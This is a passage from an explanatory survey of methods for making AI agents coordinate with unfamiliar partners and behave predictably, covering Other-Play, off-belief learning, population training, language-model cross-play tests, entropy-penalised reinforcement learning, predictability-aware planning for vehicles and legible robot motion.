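Other-Play requires the designer to know which relabellings are harmless, and even then it does not rule out every arbitrary convention. One Other-Play agent in Hanabi used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler case. Two players try to choose the same one of two levers in each of two rounds, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Relabelling the levers does not turn one plan into the other, so two Other-Play agents can learn different plans and fail to match in the second round.

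Off-belief learning (2021) instead changes what an agent infers from its partner's past moves. Its test case is a game called Cat and Dog, which *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) also uses. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can end the game for 1 point, lose 5 points to remove the wall, or choose to turn a light on or leave it off without losing points. Bob then either guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or stops for 0.5 points.

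Partners who train together learn a code, such as "on means cat", and score 10. Two strangers with codes of their own agree half the time and average 0. Off-belief learning avoids this in three steps:

1. Bob interprets Alice's move as if she had chosen it at random. The light then carries no information about the animal, a guess averages 0, and he does better to stop for 0.5.
2. Alice expects Bob to reason this way. Using the light would earn 0.5 and ending the game would earn 1, but removing the wall earns −5 + 10, or 5.
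3. She removes the wall, and Bob names the animal he sees.

Developers can repeat the procedure, replacing the random policy with the one just learned, so that agents build up further meanings in a fixed order. However, Hayler and colleagues note that an agent trained this way ignores any convention that forms during the game.

Many training methods include a bonus for random actions, which can also make agents more compatible. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy. In one of their examples, two players choose among three actions. They score 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if anyone chooses the third. Ordinary self-play settles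 on the first or second action, and separately trained agents average 0. But if the bonus keeps a partner choosing each action a third of the time, the first two actions each average 1/3 and the third averages 1, so every run comes to favour the third. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action, so the randomness disappears.

This is the same relative overgeneralisation that trapped learners in the climbing game, but here it steers agents away from plans that unfamiliar partners could not match. Forkel and colleagues report that a standard algorithm with a large bonus achieved nearly perfect cross-play in Hanabi, outperforming earlier specialised methods. In Overcooked, raising the bonus as high as 0.5 could still improve cross-play, whereas the earlier studies they knew of had used at most 0.1.

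The method would fail in the lever game if a partner pulled all ten levers equally often. Each 1-point lever would then average 0.1 points and the 0.9-point lever only 0.09, so agents would again favour the nine 1-point levers, which they cannot tell apart. Forkel and colleagues also found that in Yokai, another cooperative game, agents played extremely badly when the bonus was large enough to make all runs agree.

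### Training with many partners

Fictitious Co-Play, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2021, leaves the arbitrary conventions in place and exposes an agent to many of them:

1. Train several agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep copies of each agent from the beginning, middle and end of its training, so that the collection includes clumsy partners as well as skilled ones.
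3. Stop these copies from learning any further, and train a new agent with partners drawn from the collection.

In Overcooked, the new agent scored higher with people than self-play agents did, and people preferred working with it. Partners trained from different starting points can still behave much alike, so other methods, such as trajectory diversity, also from 2021, reward partners for behaving differently from each other.

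An agent copes better with unpredictable partners after training with a variety of them. Suppose the lever game lasts ten rounds, and each partner pulls one of the nine 1-point levers every time. A self-play agent that never changes its own lever scores an average total of 1.11 points with such a partner. An agent that has trained with all nine kinds of partner learns to copy the partner's first pull from the second round on, and its average total is 9.11. Training with varied partners makes the agent unsure which lever a new partner will pull, instead of confident in a wrong forecast, and one observation removes that uncertainty. The agent itself doesn't have to behave randomly, or differently from others trained in the same way.

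This benefit depends on having time to observe the partner. In a single round, practice with nine kinds of partner doesn't help, because each 1-point lever earns 0.11 on average and the 0.9 lever, which none of the partners pulls, earns nothing. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi and did not get high cross-play scores. In hindsight, they found this unsurprising, since the approach was bound to fail in the lever game.

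The training partners also need to include some that adapt. If two agents have each learned to copy a steady partner's last lever, they will swap levers forever when paired, unless one of them sometimes repeats its own choice.

### The Pittsburgh Left

Yang and colleagues (2021), the source of the Pittsburgh Left example, use it to argue for training automated vehicles among varied drivers. A vehicle that has only met drivers who wait for oncoming traffic before turning left may set off on green into the path of one who turns first. Simulators at the time mostly used cars that followed simple scripts or replayed recorded journeys, and a replayed car does not react to the vehicle under test. Yang and colleagues propose simulated drivers that learn from each other, and expect customs like the Pittsburgh Left to emerge among them. Their paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments.

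Yang and colleagues have weak evidence for attributing 86% of automated vehicles' crashes in California in 2018 to overly conservative driving. The figure is the sum of crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one from behind (57%) or sideswiped it (29%), whatever the cause.

The Pittsburgh example is a reason to vary the drivers that a vehicle trains with, but not the vehicles on the road. Suppose 30% of oncoming drivers turn early in Pittsburgh and 1% do elsewhere. Under the crossing game's payoffs, going is worthwhile only if the other car goes less than one time in six, so a well-trained vehicle should wait in Pittsburgh and go elsewhere. A whole fleet can share this single policy, and local drivers can learn to expect it. If half the fleet waited and the other half went, an oncoming driver would face one extra bit of uncertainty each time.

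Yang and colleagues also point out that a player who always picks rock will lose to one who picks paper, so a player needs a range of strategies. That applies to contests, whereas two drivers at a junction both gain if each predicts the other correctly. Their paper does suggest one reason for drivers to differ, since ambulances and police cars may need to drive more aggressively. Other drivers can recognise these vehicles by their markings and sirens, like the cars with stickers in the first section.

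A self-driving vehicle's training partners should include copies of itself. Hayler and colleagues cite a video from July 2024 in which two Waymo vehicles hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. Such caution works well with human drivers who push ahead but fails when both vehicles are equally cautious.

### Language models as partners

Large language models learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, so separately built models have more in common than two players facing unlabelled levers. Hayler and colleagues tested whether this is enough for them to coordinate. They used nine small games, including Cat and Dog, told the models how cross-play works and asked them to aim for a high cross-play score. In one set of tests, each model wrote programs that could play both Alice and Bob:

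| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs. Pairing two programs by the same model shows how much this randomness matters. Gemini's programs always agreed with each other, so their failures with other models came from differing conventions. Claude's programs each worked well alone but mostly clashed with each other, so the convention in each program depended on chance. These figures are rough because each same-model average comes from three pairs of programs. Removing the wall would have guaranteed 5 points in every pairing.

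Many of the conventions had a rationale that seemed natural but wasn't the only one possible. Some programs paired "cat" with "on" because each came first in its list. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they paired "cat" with "off".

In another set of tests, Hayler and colleagues had models choose each move themselves instead of writing a program, and asked for the same move 100 times to measure how random the choice was. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the light. Paired with itself, the model averaged −0.75, about what random guessing would earn. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall at most 11% of the time, compared with about 75% for the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 removed it 74% of the time at its highest reasoning setting but never at its lowest.

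Similar mistakes occurred in a small version of Hanabi, where one player often assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played and the other did not. In the full game, according to Hayler and colleagues, the strongest language-model agents average about 15 points, even with a lenient scoring rule and software to help with deductions. Experienced people score over 20, and the best agents trained for zero-shot coordination score over 24.

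Shared meanings sometimes help agents coordinate. One game had two equally good codes for cards 1 and 2, using actions A and C. Most programs paired A with 1 and C with 2, and different models averaged 9.5 out of 10, compared with 8 for the safe option. But shared meanings can also conflict with payoffs. When one lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow on it, Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher payment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

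In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on multiple-choice questions where the aim is to give the same answer as a stranger. The main group of models roughly matched people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse than people in Nottingham, where many focal points depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed more often. Longer reasoning did not help, and one model often wrote an elaborate justification before choosing the first option on the list. The experimenters had shuffled the options, so choosing the first one did not help players coordinate. Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised agreement to the human level or above.

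Hayler and colleagues tried a remedy closer to Other-Play. They gave all the models the same short instruction to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. In Cat and Dog, the average score for programs written by different models rose from −0.5 to 4.5. When four models chose their own moves, all 16 pairings scored 5 in every game.

The same text lowered scores in a game similar to Cat and Dog but played over ten rounds, which gives partners time to work out a code. Without the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 when paired with itself, though 4% of its games failed. With the text, it never failed, but it gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50.

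## How can an agent be made predictable by training or planning?

Agents that avoid arbitrary conventions are easier for strangers to work with, but their training doesn't reward predictability. Developers can make it an explicit goal by subtracting a penalty for unpredictable behaviour from an agent's training reward, or by having the agent compare each plan with what others probably expect of it. TeamReg used such a penalty for teammates that train together, but the methods below suit agents that will meet people and machines that took no part in their training.

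### A price on entropy

Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), the method that Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose, trains an agent to maximise

expected reward − k × entropy rate

The developer chooses k, the weight of the penalty for unpredictability. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a busy route, with an expected reward of 10 and an entropy rate of 1 bit per step, or by a quiet one, with an expected reward of 9 and an entropy rate of 0.2 bits per step. The quiet route scores higher when 9 − 0.2k is more than 10 − k, which means k must be above 1.25.

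Rewards arrive step by step, so PARL needs to charge for entropy step by step too. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The local entropy of a state x is then the uncertainty about the next state y:

l(x) = Σ P(x,y) log₂(1/P(x,y))

Here P(x,y) is the probability that the agent moves from x to y, and the sum is over all possible next states. The entropy rate is the long-run average of the local entropy over the states the agent visits.

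The local entropy cannot serve as a reward, though. It depends on how often the agent would take each action in that state, while reinforcement learning needs a reward for the action that the agent actually took. PARL therefore uses a surrogate, the uncertainty that remains about the next state once the agent has chosen an action u:

s(x,u) = Σ P(x,u,y) log₂(1/P(x,u,y))

The taxi driver from the first section, who tosses a coin at every corner, shows the difference. Suppose that on ice a taxi goes the way it steers 90% of the time and slides straight on otherwise. In bits per corner:

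| Driver | Road | Local entropy | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | Dry | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | Dry | 1 | 0 |
| Always turns left | Icy | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin | Icy | 1.37 | 0.47 |

The surrogate leaves out the driver's own randomness. It is never higher than the local entropy, and the two are equal if the policy is deterministic. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use these facts to prove that some deterministic policy has the lowest possible entropy rate, and that an agent can find it by minimising the surrogate:

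1. The surrogate depends only on the state and the action, so minimising its average is a standard problem. A known theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy, d, solves it.
2. Because d is deterministic, its entropy rate equals its average surrogate.
3. Any other policy has an entropy rate at least as high as its own average surrogate, which is at least as high as that of d. So no policy has a lower entropy rate than d.

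Random policies can still score as low as d on the surrogate. On a dry road, the coin-tossing driver has a surrogate of zero, the lowest possible, although a passenger faces one bit of uncertainty at every corner. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider this an advantage because the penalty does not directly discourage exploration. A developer can remove the remaining randomness after training by having the agent always take the average of the actions it might choose, as the researchers did in some of their tests. The proof is also limited to entropy. Once the reward is included, they show only that training reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

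### Training with a learned model

The agent does not know the probabilities in these formulas, so PARL estimates them during training by repeating four steps:

1. The agent acts for a while with its current policy, and the program stores what happens.
2. A neural network learns from the stored data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. The program uses the network's errors to estimate the surrogate at each step, and averages the results.
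4. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and the surrogate, then shifts the policy towards more reward and less entropy, with k as the exchange rate.

The estimates do not have to be perfect. In a world of 1,000 states, if the network misplaces at most 1% of the probability, the surrogate is off by less than 0.2 bits.

Robots and cars move through continuous space, so the program models the next state as normally distributed around the network's prediction. Up to a constant, the surrogate is then the logarithm of the squared prediction error, which is negative when the error is less than 1. The team found it more stable to penalise the variance itself, because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity when the outcome of an action is certain.

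Two small tasks on a grid show the penalty's effect. In one, a moving obstacle was in the agent's way. The agent could stop it by using a switch, but this cut its reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.95. Ordinary agents dodged the obstacle, while PARL agents switched it off. In the other, part of the floor was slippery, and an agent that crossed it had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. PARL agents consistently walked around the slippery part.

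The penalty covers all uncertainty in the state the agent observes, including the movements of others. An agent can therefore lower the penalty by moving more regularly, keeping away from others, or stopping them from moving. A developer would not want the agent to stop a person from moving.

A heavy penalty can also greatly reduce reward. A simulated four-legged robot averaged 3,014 points without a penalty, 3,185 with k at 0.05 and only 1,218 with k at 0.5. At the highest setting, it lasted an average of 986 steps out of 1,000, compared with 808 without the penalty. Since it rarely fell but scored so little, it was probably doing little more than staying upright.

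### Slower on the highway, faster in the roundabout

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also trained simulated cars to drive among other vehicles on a highway and through a roundabout. The cars earned reward for keeping to a desired speed and lost it for collisions. The baseline is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method, to which they added the entropy penalty:

| Scene | Training | Entropy rate | Average speed | Steps per episode | Total reward |
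|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | PPO | −0.88 | 5.62 | 24.4 | 18.9 |
| Highway | k = 0.1 | −1.43 | 5.11 | 28.6 | 21.1 |
| Highway | k = 0.5 | −1.51 | 5.06 | 29.6 | 21.0 |
| Highway | k = 1 | −1.51 | 5.05 | 29.6 | 20.9 |
| Roundabout | PPO | −0.23 | 2.80 | 32.9 | 29.3 |
| Roundabout | k = 0.1 | −0.28 | 2.65 | 33.0 | 28.9 |
| Roundabout | k = 0.5 | −2.13 | 3.75 | 23.5 | 18.0 |
| Roundabout | k = 1 | −2.21 | 3.79 | 22.1 | 16.8 |

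On the highway, the penalised cars slowed down and stopped overtaking. The entropy rate, measured as the average logarithm of the squared prediction error, fell from −0.88 to −1.51, which means the typical error shrank by about 27%. The cars received slightly less reward per step because they drove more slowly, but their episodes lasted longer and their total reward rose.

In the roundabout, a light penalty changed little. With k at 0.5, the typical prediction error fell by about 61%, but the car drove 34% faster than the baseline and its episodes were 29% shorter. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the roundabout is the main source of complexity, so the cars cross it as fast as possible at a constant speed. A crash normally ends an episode in this simulator, so the shorter episodes and lower reward suggest more crashes in the roundabout, and the longer episodes on the highway suggest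 fewer there. However, the paper gives no collision counts.

An agent with low entropy can still be unsafe. In the crossing game, a car that always goes has zero entropy, but other drivers can avoid it only if they know it always goes and have time to yield. Safe driving can also raise the entropy rate, because a driver at a roundabout often has to wait for a gap, and the length of the wait depends on other drivers. A penalty on entropy can therefore supplement a strong penalty on collisions but not replace it.

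The measured entropy rates also assume an observer who knows the agent's action, because the prediction network receives it as an input. A driver in the next lane would have to guess the action too. Plots of the walking robots' movements give more direct evidence that PARL made behaviour regular. Over ten episodes, robots trained with the penalty generally kept to a much smaller range of heights and angles than those trained without it.

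### Using fewer bits

An earlier method, from *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), limits the information that an agent takes in. In the paper's example, a camera may supply millions of bits, while a car needs only a few to keep to its lane. An agent that relies on many bits may overfit, learning details that matter only in its training task.

In Robust Predictable Control (RPC), a network called the encoder turns each state into a short internal description, z, and the agent chooses its action from z alone. Another network forecasts the next description before the agent observes the next state. Training then maximises an adjusted reward:

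reward + λ × (log m(z) − log φ(z))

Here m(z) is the forecast probability of the description, φ(z) is the probability the encoder assigns it after observing the state, and λ is the penalty per bit. Suppose that observing the road makes the description certain. The observation then uses 1 bit if the forecast probability was 1/2, but only 0.15 bits if it was 0.9. The agent can therefore use fewer bits by forecasting better or by staying in situations that are easy to forecast.

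Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on two driving tasks in the same simulator that Jarne Ornia and colleagues later used. In one, the agent could overtake by driving into the oncoming lane, and agents with a tighter limit on bits overtook fewer cars. In the other, the agent had to stay in its lane. It used more bits when within 15 metres of another car, and agents with a tight limit avoided this by staying more than 30 metres behind. Both methods led to calmer driving on an open road, although neither group wrote a rule against overtaking or tailgating.

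Using less information also made agents more robust. Simulated walking robots that used less information kept more of their reward when the experimenters withheld observations, made the robots heavier or reduced friction. At a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, a two-legged walker scored 3,562 points with RPC and 1,978 with the best alternative.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent loses at most √(C/2) of the highest reward that any run could earn if it stops observing and relies on its own forecasts. Here, C is the number of bits the agent uses per episode when it does observe. With C at 0.02, the loss is at most 10% of that reward. Once C reaches 2, the limit is at least 100% of that reward and is therefore uninformative. An agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation exceeds 2 bits in seven steps.

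The main drawback of RPC is that agents using few bits often earn less reward on the tasks they train for. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared RPC with a version of PARL on three simulated walking robots. On HalfCheetah, PARL's agents earned 11,134 with an entropy rate of −0.02, while the better of two RPC settings earned 6,004 with an entropy rate of 2.55. On a one-legged hopper, RPC's best agents earned about as much as PARL's, 2,667 against 2,645, but were much harder to predict. The comparison favours PARL because PARL trains agents to lower the entropy rate and RPC does not. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call it "merely qualitative".

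### Predicting an action after the fact

A more recent method puts the penalty on the agent's sequence of actions. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) argue that RPC performs poorly because its agents choose actions using too little information about the state, so they let their agents use as much as they need. A separate network learns to predict each action, and the agent's reward includes α times the logarithm of the probability that this network gave to the action taken. This term lowers the reward slightly for an action with a probability of 0.9 and much more for one with a probability of 0.01.

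You et al. tested the method on six simulated tasks, mostly walking or running, with robots that included two humanoids. The robots developed more regular, repetitive gaits. According to the paper, they also earned more reward than robots trained with RPC and coped better with sensor noise and changes in mass. Repetition suits walking because a good gait is a cycle, but it may suit city driving less, because a car has to keep responding to other road users.

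The network predicts each action from the previous action and the states before and after the action. A bystander has not seen the later state before the agent acts, so the bonus is a poor measure of what they could forecast. For example, a pedestrian needs to know which way a taxi will turn before seeing which street it enters.

In principle, the coin-tossing taxi driver avoids the penalty in all three methods. PARL's network is given the action, so on a dry road it can predict where the taxi will go. RPC penalises the use of information from the road, and a driver who tosses a coin doesn't need any. The network used by You and colleagues is given the place where the taxi ended up. The reward usually prevents coin-tossing because one turn leads to the destination sooner than the other. It does not help when two choices are equally good, as when robots meet in a corridor and can pass on either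 side. Methods that reward regular behaviour also do nothing to make two agents settle on the same side.

### Planning to match a forecast

Chiva Gil and colleagues use a forecast to break such ties during planning. Many robots and automated vehicles already have a model that predicts where others will go. Chiva Gil and colleagues also run this model on the agent itself to estimate what others expect it to do. The planner then penalizes plans that depart from that estimate.

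They derive the charge from a quantity called free energy. Let p be the model's forecast of the agent's path, and let S(x) be the cost of a path x in time, effort and so on. The free energy is

F = −λ log E_p[exp(−S(x)/λ)]

where E_p means the average over paths drawn from the forecast. F is an average cost in which cheap paths count for more. With a very large λ, it is close to the ordinary average, and with a very small λ, it is close to the cost of the cheapest path that the forecast allows.

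The agent does not draw its path from the forecast. It has a plan, q, which is also a distribution because the agent can't follow a path exactly. An average over p becomes an average over q if each path is weighted by p(x)/q(x):

F = −λ log E_q[exp(−S(x)/λ) × p(x)/q(x)]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside the average, and allowing for the minus sign, gives

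F ≤ E_q[S(x)] + λ KL(q||p)

The planner minimises J + λ KL(plan||prediction), where J is the plan's expected cost, including the cost of the control actions, and λ weights the plan's KL divergence from the prediction.

The total reaches its lowest value, F, when the plan gives each path a probability proportional to p(x) × exp(−S(x)/λ). This compromise favours paths that are expected and have a low S(x). F does not depend on the plan, so the derivation does not prove that this total is the best one to minimise.

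Suppose a robot can pass someone on the right at a cost of 1.2 or on the left at a cost of 1, and the forecast gives a 90% probability that it will go right. When the robot definitely chooses one side, the KL divergence equals the surprisal of that choice, which is 0.15 bits for the right and 3.32 for the left. With λ at 1, the totals are 1.35 and 4.32, so the robot goes right even though the left has a slightly lower cost. It would go left only if λ were below about 0.06. If both sides had the same cost, the robot would go right for any λ above zero.

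An agent is penalised less for an unexpected move when others' forecast of its position is less certain. If the forecast is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a plan that departs from its centre by a distance d adds d²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence. A departure of 1 metre adds 2 if σ is 0.5 metres, but only 0.125 if σ is 2 metres.

Forecasts change as new observations arrive, so the planner shrinks the penalty by a constant factor for each step further ahead. In one experiment, the factor was 0.6, so a penalty five steps later counted about 8% as much. To find a good plan, the planner tries many random variations on its previous plan and averages them, giving the most weight to those that score best. It then carries out the first step and plans again.

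### Ending standoffs

Chiva Gil and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which robots had to swap places, running each task 50 times. In one, four robots started at the corners of a square. They measured planning effort, which is how much a robot's plan changes on average from one step to the next. Robots keep revising their plans when they can't tell which side the others will take. In the four-robot task, average planning effort fell from 2.12 without the penalty to 0.52 with λ at 2.5, and doubling λ to 5 only lowered it to 0.50. With λ at 5, it fell by 79% and 68% in the other two tasks. The robots broke the safety limits once or twice in each task without the penalty and never with it.

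They then simulated cars at a T-junction and in a lane merge, using a prediction model that had learned from driving data. Each setting had 30 runs, with small changes in the starting positions and speeds:

| Scene | Result | λ = 0 | λ = 2.5 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | Deadlocks | 30.0% | 0% | 0% |
| T-junction | Distance travelled | 30.2 m | 51.2 m | 47.0 m |
| Lane merge | Deadlocks | 73.3% | 0% | 0% |
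| Lane merge | Distance travelled | 46.9 m | 75.8 m | 69.9 m |

The cars deadlocked in 9 of 30 runs at the junction and 22 of 30 merges without the penalty, and in none with it. Zero in 30 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the improvement is much too large to be chance. The merging car consistently gave way, as human drivers typically expect, although nobody had programmed this rule. The cars picked it up from the prediction model, which works here as a shared convention.

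Planning effort rose in these scenes, from 1.37 to 2.32 at the junction when λ was 2.5. Chiva Gil and colleagues explain that the forecasts did not follow the road exactly, so the penalty pulled each car off its path and the car had to keep correcting. Deadlocks may also account for part of the difference, because a stationary car has little to replan.

### Replayed traffic

In a further experiment, the planner drove one car in four scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. It took the place of a human driver while all the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. Each setting had 30 runs, and λ had to be much larger than before because the planner's other costs were on a different scale. The table gives the share of runs with a collision and the average distance travelled:

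| Scene | λ = 0 | λ = 75 | λ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 43.3%, 74.5 m | 0%, 68.4 m | 0%, 55.8 m |
| Second crossing | 86.6%, 75.8 m | 0%, 55.4 m | 23.3%, 37.5 m |
| Intersection | 26.6%, 69.7 m | 0%, 72.7 m | 0%, 71.9 m |
| Emergency | 53.3%, 61.4 m | 0%, 68.9 m | 0%, 60.1 m |

Chiva Gil and colleagues attribute the disappearance of the collisions to better forecasts by the car itself. Its prediction model had learned from human driving, so it made worse predictions when the car drove in ways that no human in the data did. It might then wrongly predict that another vehicle would yield. The improvement could not have come from other vehicles finding the car easier to predict, because they could not react to it.

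Another likely reason is that the penalty kept the car closer to the path of the driver it replaced, and that path fitted the recorded traffic. In the second crossing, the car's average distance from that path fell from 12.7 to 4.6 when λ was 75. The experiment is therefore good evidence for imitating human drivers, but much weaker evidence that being predictable makes other road users safer.

Putting more weight on predictability did not always reduce collisions. In the second crossing, they returned in 7 of the 30 runs when λ rose to 120. The car then travelled only half as far as it did without the penalty, so it may have been too slow to clear the crossing before a replayed vehicle arrived. A real driver might have avoided the collision by braking.

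### When others expect the wrong thing

Chiva Gil and colleagues also show that the penalty can stop an agent from achieving its goal. A robot had to reach goal B, but a simulated observer initially believed with 70% probability that it was heading for goal A, on the opposite side of its starting point. The observer updated this belief after each movement. When λ was 20 or 40, the robot never reached B.

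The failure is self-reinforcing. Suppose the robot's first step is a compromise that the observer considers twice as likely from a robot heading for A as from one heading for B. The observer's belief in A rises from 70% to 82%, and the surprisal of heading for B rises from 1.74 to 2.50 bits. Turning towards B now carries a larger penalty than it did at the start, so the next step leans further towards A. With a smaller λ, the robot reached B and gradually corrected the observer's belief. If λ is too small, though, the robot's behaviour may still surprise the observer.

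The robot in this experiment had access to the observer's beliefs. In practice, an agent has only its prediction model, and Chiva Gil and colleagues assume that the model's predictions are close to what others expect. Suppose the model predicts with probability 0.9 that a robot will keep right, but a visitor expects with the same probability that it will keep left. If the robot follows the model and keeps right, the visitor's surprise is 3.32 bits. A larger λ makes this mistake more likely. The assumption is most realistic in a warehouse where every vehicle runs the same model. For road traffic, manufacturers would have to agree on a common model, as a later section discusses.

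No single λ suits every situation. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest raising it when safety matters most. They also mention dropping the weighting and instead making the agent as predictable as possible while keeping its performance above a set level. This would have helped the robot heading for B if the required performance included reaching the goal.

The tests of PARL, RPC and predictability-aware planning, and those by You and colleagues, all took place in simulation or with replayed traffic, and the observers were models, not people. A trial in which people watch an agent and try to predict its next move would show whether lower entropy or a smaller KL divergence makes the agent easier for them to predict.

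### Forecasts that react to the plan

A planner that treats other vehicles' paths as fixed can leave a car waiting forever for a gap that would open if the car moved. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that makes a separate forecast of the other vehicles for each plan it is considering. It can then compare what they would probably do if the car held back or edged forward.

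The prediction model generates several possible responses to each plan, such as a driver in the next lane slowing down or keeping going. The planner averages the plan's penalties and collision risks over these responses. This favours plans that reveal the other driver's intentions early, such as inching forward during a merge to see whether the next car leaves room. Mustafa and colleagues report that this planner was safer and more efficient than planners with fixed forecasts in simulations where the other vehicles could react.

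The approach needs much more computation. With 500 plans and ten responses to each, for example, the program has to simulate 5,000 futures every time it plans. A car that expects others to react may also drive aggressively, counting on them to get out of its way. Mustafa and colleagues try to limit this by including responses in which the other driver does not yield.

By inching forward, the car mainly learns what others will do. Whether this also makes the car easier to predict depends on how they interpret the movement. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) uses another method based on free energy to help robots both predict others and be predictable. Each robot keeps beliefs about which arrangement of goals the group is pursuing, updates them by watching the others, and chooses its movements partly to influence what the others believe.

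All these planners depend on forecasts, so their collision checks can fail if someone does something the model did not predict. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes an alternative that assumes only a limit on how others can move and prepares for the worst case. If a pedestrian can walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction, the robot has to treat a circle 12 metres across as occupied three seconds from now. This works however unpredictable the pedestrian is, as long as the limit holds. In a dense crowd, though, these circles can cover all the space ahead, and the robot stops because it can't find a safe path.

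## How can an agent's movement show what it will do?

A robot can move exactly as people expect and still not show them where it is going. Suppose two cups stand side by side on a table and a robot arm reaches straight for one of them. The movement won't surprise anyone who knows which cup is the target. But a person who wants to pick up the other cup can't tell which one that is until the arm is nearly there.

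In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties of motion that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect (P(path|goal) is high). It is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it early and confidently (P(goal|path so far) is high). Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

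Predictability in this sense is narrower than the ability to forecast an agent's next action, because it assumes that the observer already knows the goal. An observer who doesn't know the goal is like the driver in the first section who cannot tell left-passers from right-passers. Legible motion helps this observer infer the goal, just as the stickers on those cars help the driver tell the two groups apart.

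### Two cups

To infer a goal from part of a path, an observer needs some idea of how the robot would move towards each goal. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, assume that people expect efficient movement, so a path with cost C has a probability proportional to exp(−C). After part of the path, the probability of each goal is then

P(goal|path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

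The extra distance is the distance the agent has travelled so far, plus the shortest distance from its current position to the goal, minus the shortest distance from the start to the goal. If the agent's path would be a long detour on the way to a goal, that is evidence that the agent is not heading there.

Suppose that the cups are 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Both are equally likely at first, and each centimetre of travel costs 0.1. The robot wants the right-hand cup. Halfway along the straight path, the hand has wasted nothing if it is going right and 4.4 cm if it is going left, so the probability of the right-hand cup is

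1 / (1 + exp(−0.44)) = 61%

The hand could instead head for a point 15 cm to the right and 20 cm forward, and then turn in towards the cup. When it reaches that point, it has wasted 4.4 cm if it is going to the right-hand cup but 15.8 cm if it is going to the left-hand one, and the probability that it is going to the right-hand cup is 76%.

The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

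legibility = ∫ P(true goal|path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the total time, so the weight falls steadily to zero. The table approximates the score from three points, with weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| Distance forward | Straight path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 54% | 61% |
| 20 cm | 61% | 76% |
| 30 cm | 73% | 81% |
| Legibility score | 0.59 | 0.69 |
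| Path length | 41.2 cm | 45.6 cm |

The detour is more legible but less predictable. Someone who knows the robot wants the right-hand cup would consider the straight path about 1.6 times as likely as the detour.

Whether the extra distance is worthwhile depends on how the other person uses the information. At 20 cm per second, the detour delays the robot by 0.2 seconds. But a person who waits until they are 75% sure can reach for the other cup 0.4 seconds sooner, so the pair may finish earlier. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested such movements in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that predictable and legible motion improved performance and increased people's trust and comfort.

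### When a straight path is clear enough

Exaggeration helps only if the efficient path to the true goal would also be fairly efficient for another goal. Suppose one cup is 40 cm in front of the hand and another is 40 cm behind it. After the hand has moved 10 cm straight forward, reaching the cup behind would take 20 cm more travel in total than a direct path, and the probability that the hand is reaching for the cup in front is 88%. A detour would weaken this evidence. Predictable and legible motion are also the same when the hand reaches for the middle of three cups in a row, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the outer cups.

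Legibility and predictability conflict most when the goals are close together. The robot then has to exaggerate its movement more, and Dragan and Srinivasa found that the same is true when the goals are nearer to its hand. Obstacles can also make the two conflict. In one of their examples, the legible path ran much closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because passing on that side indicated the right goal.

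### Too much exaggeration

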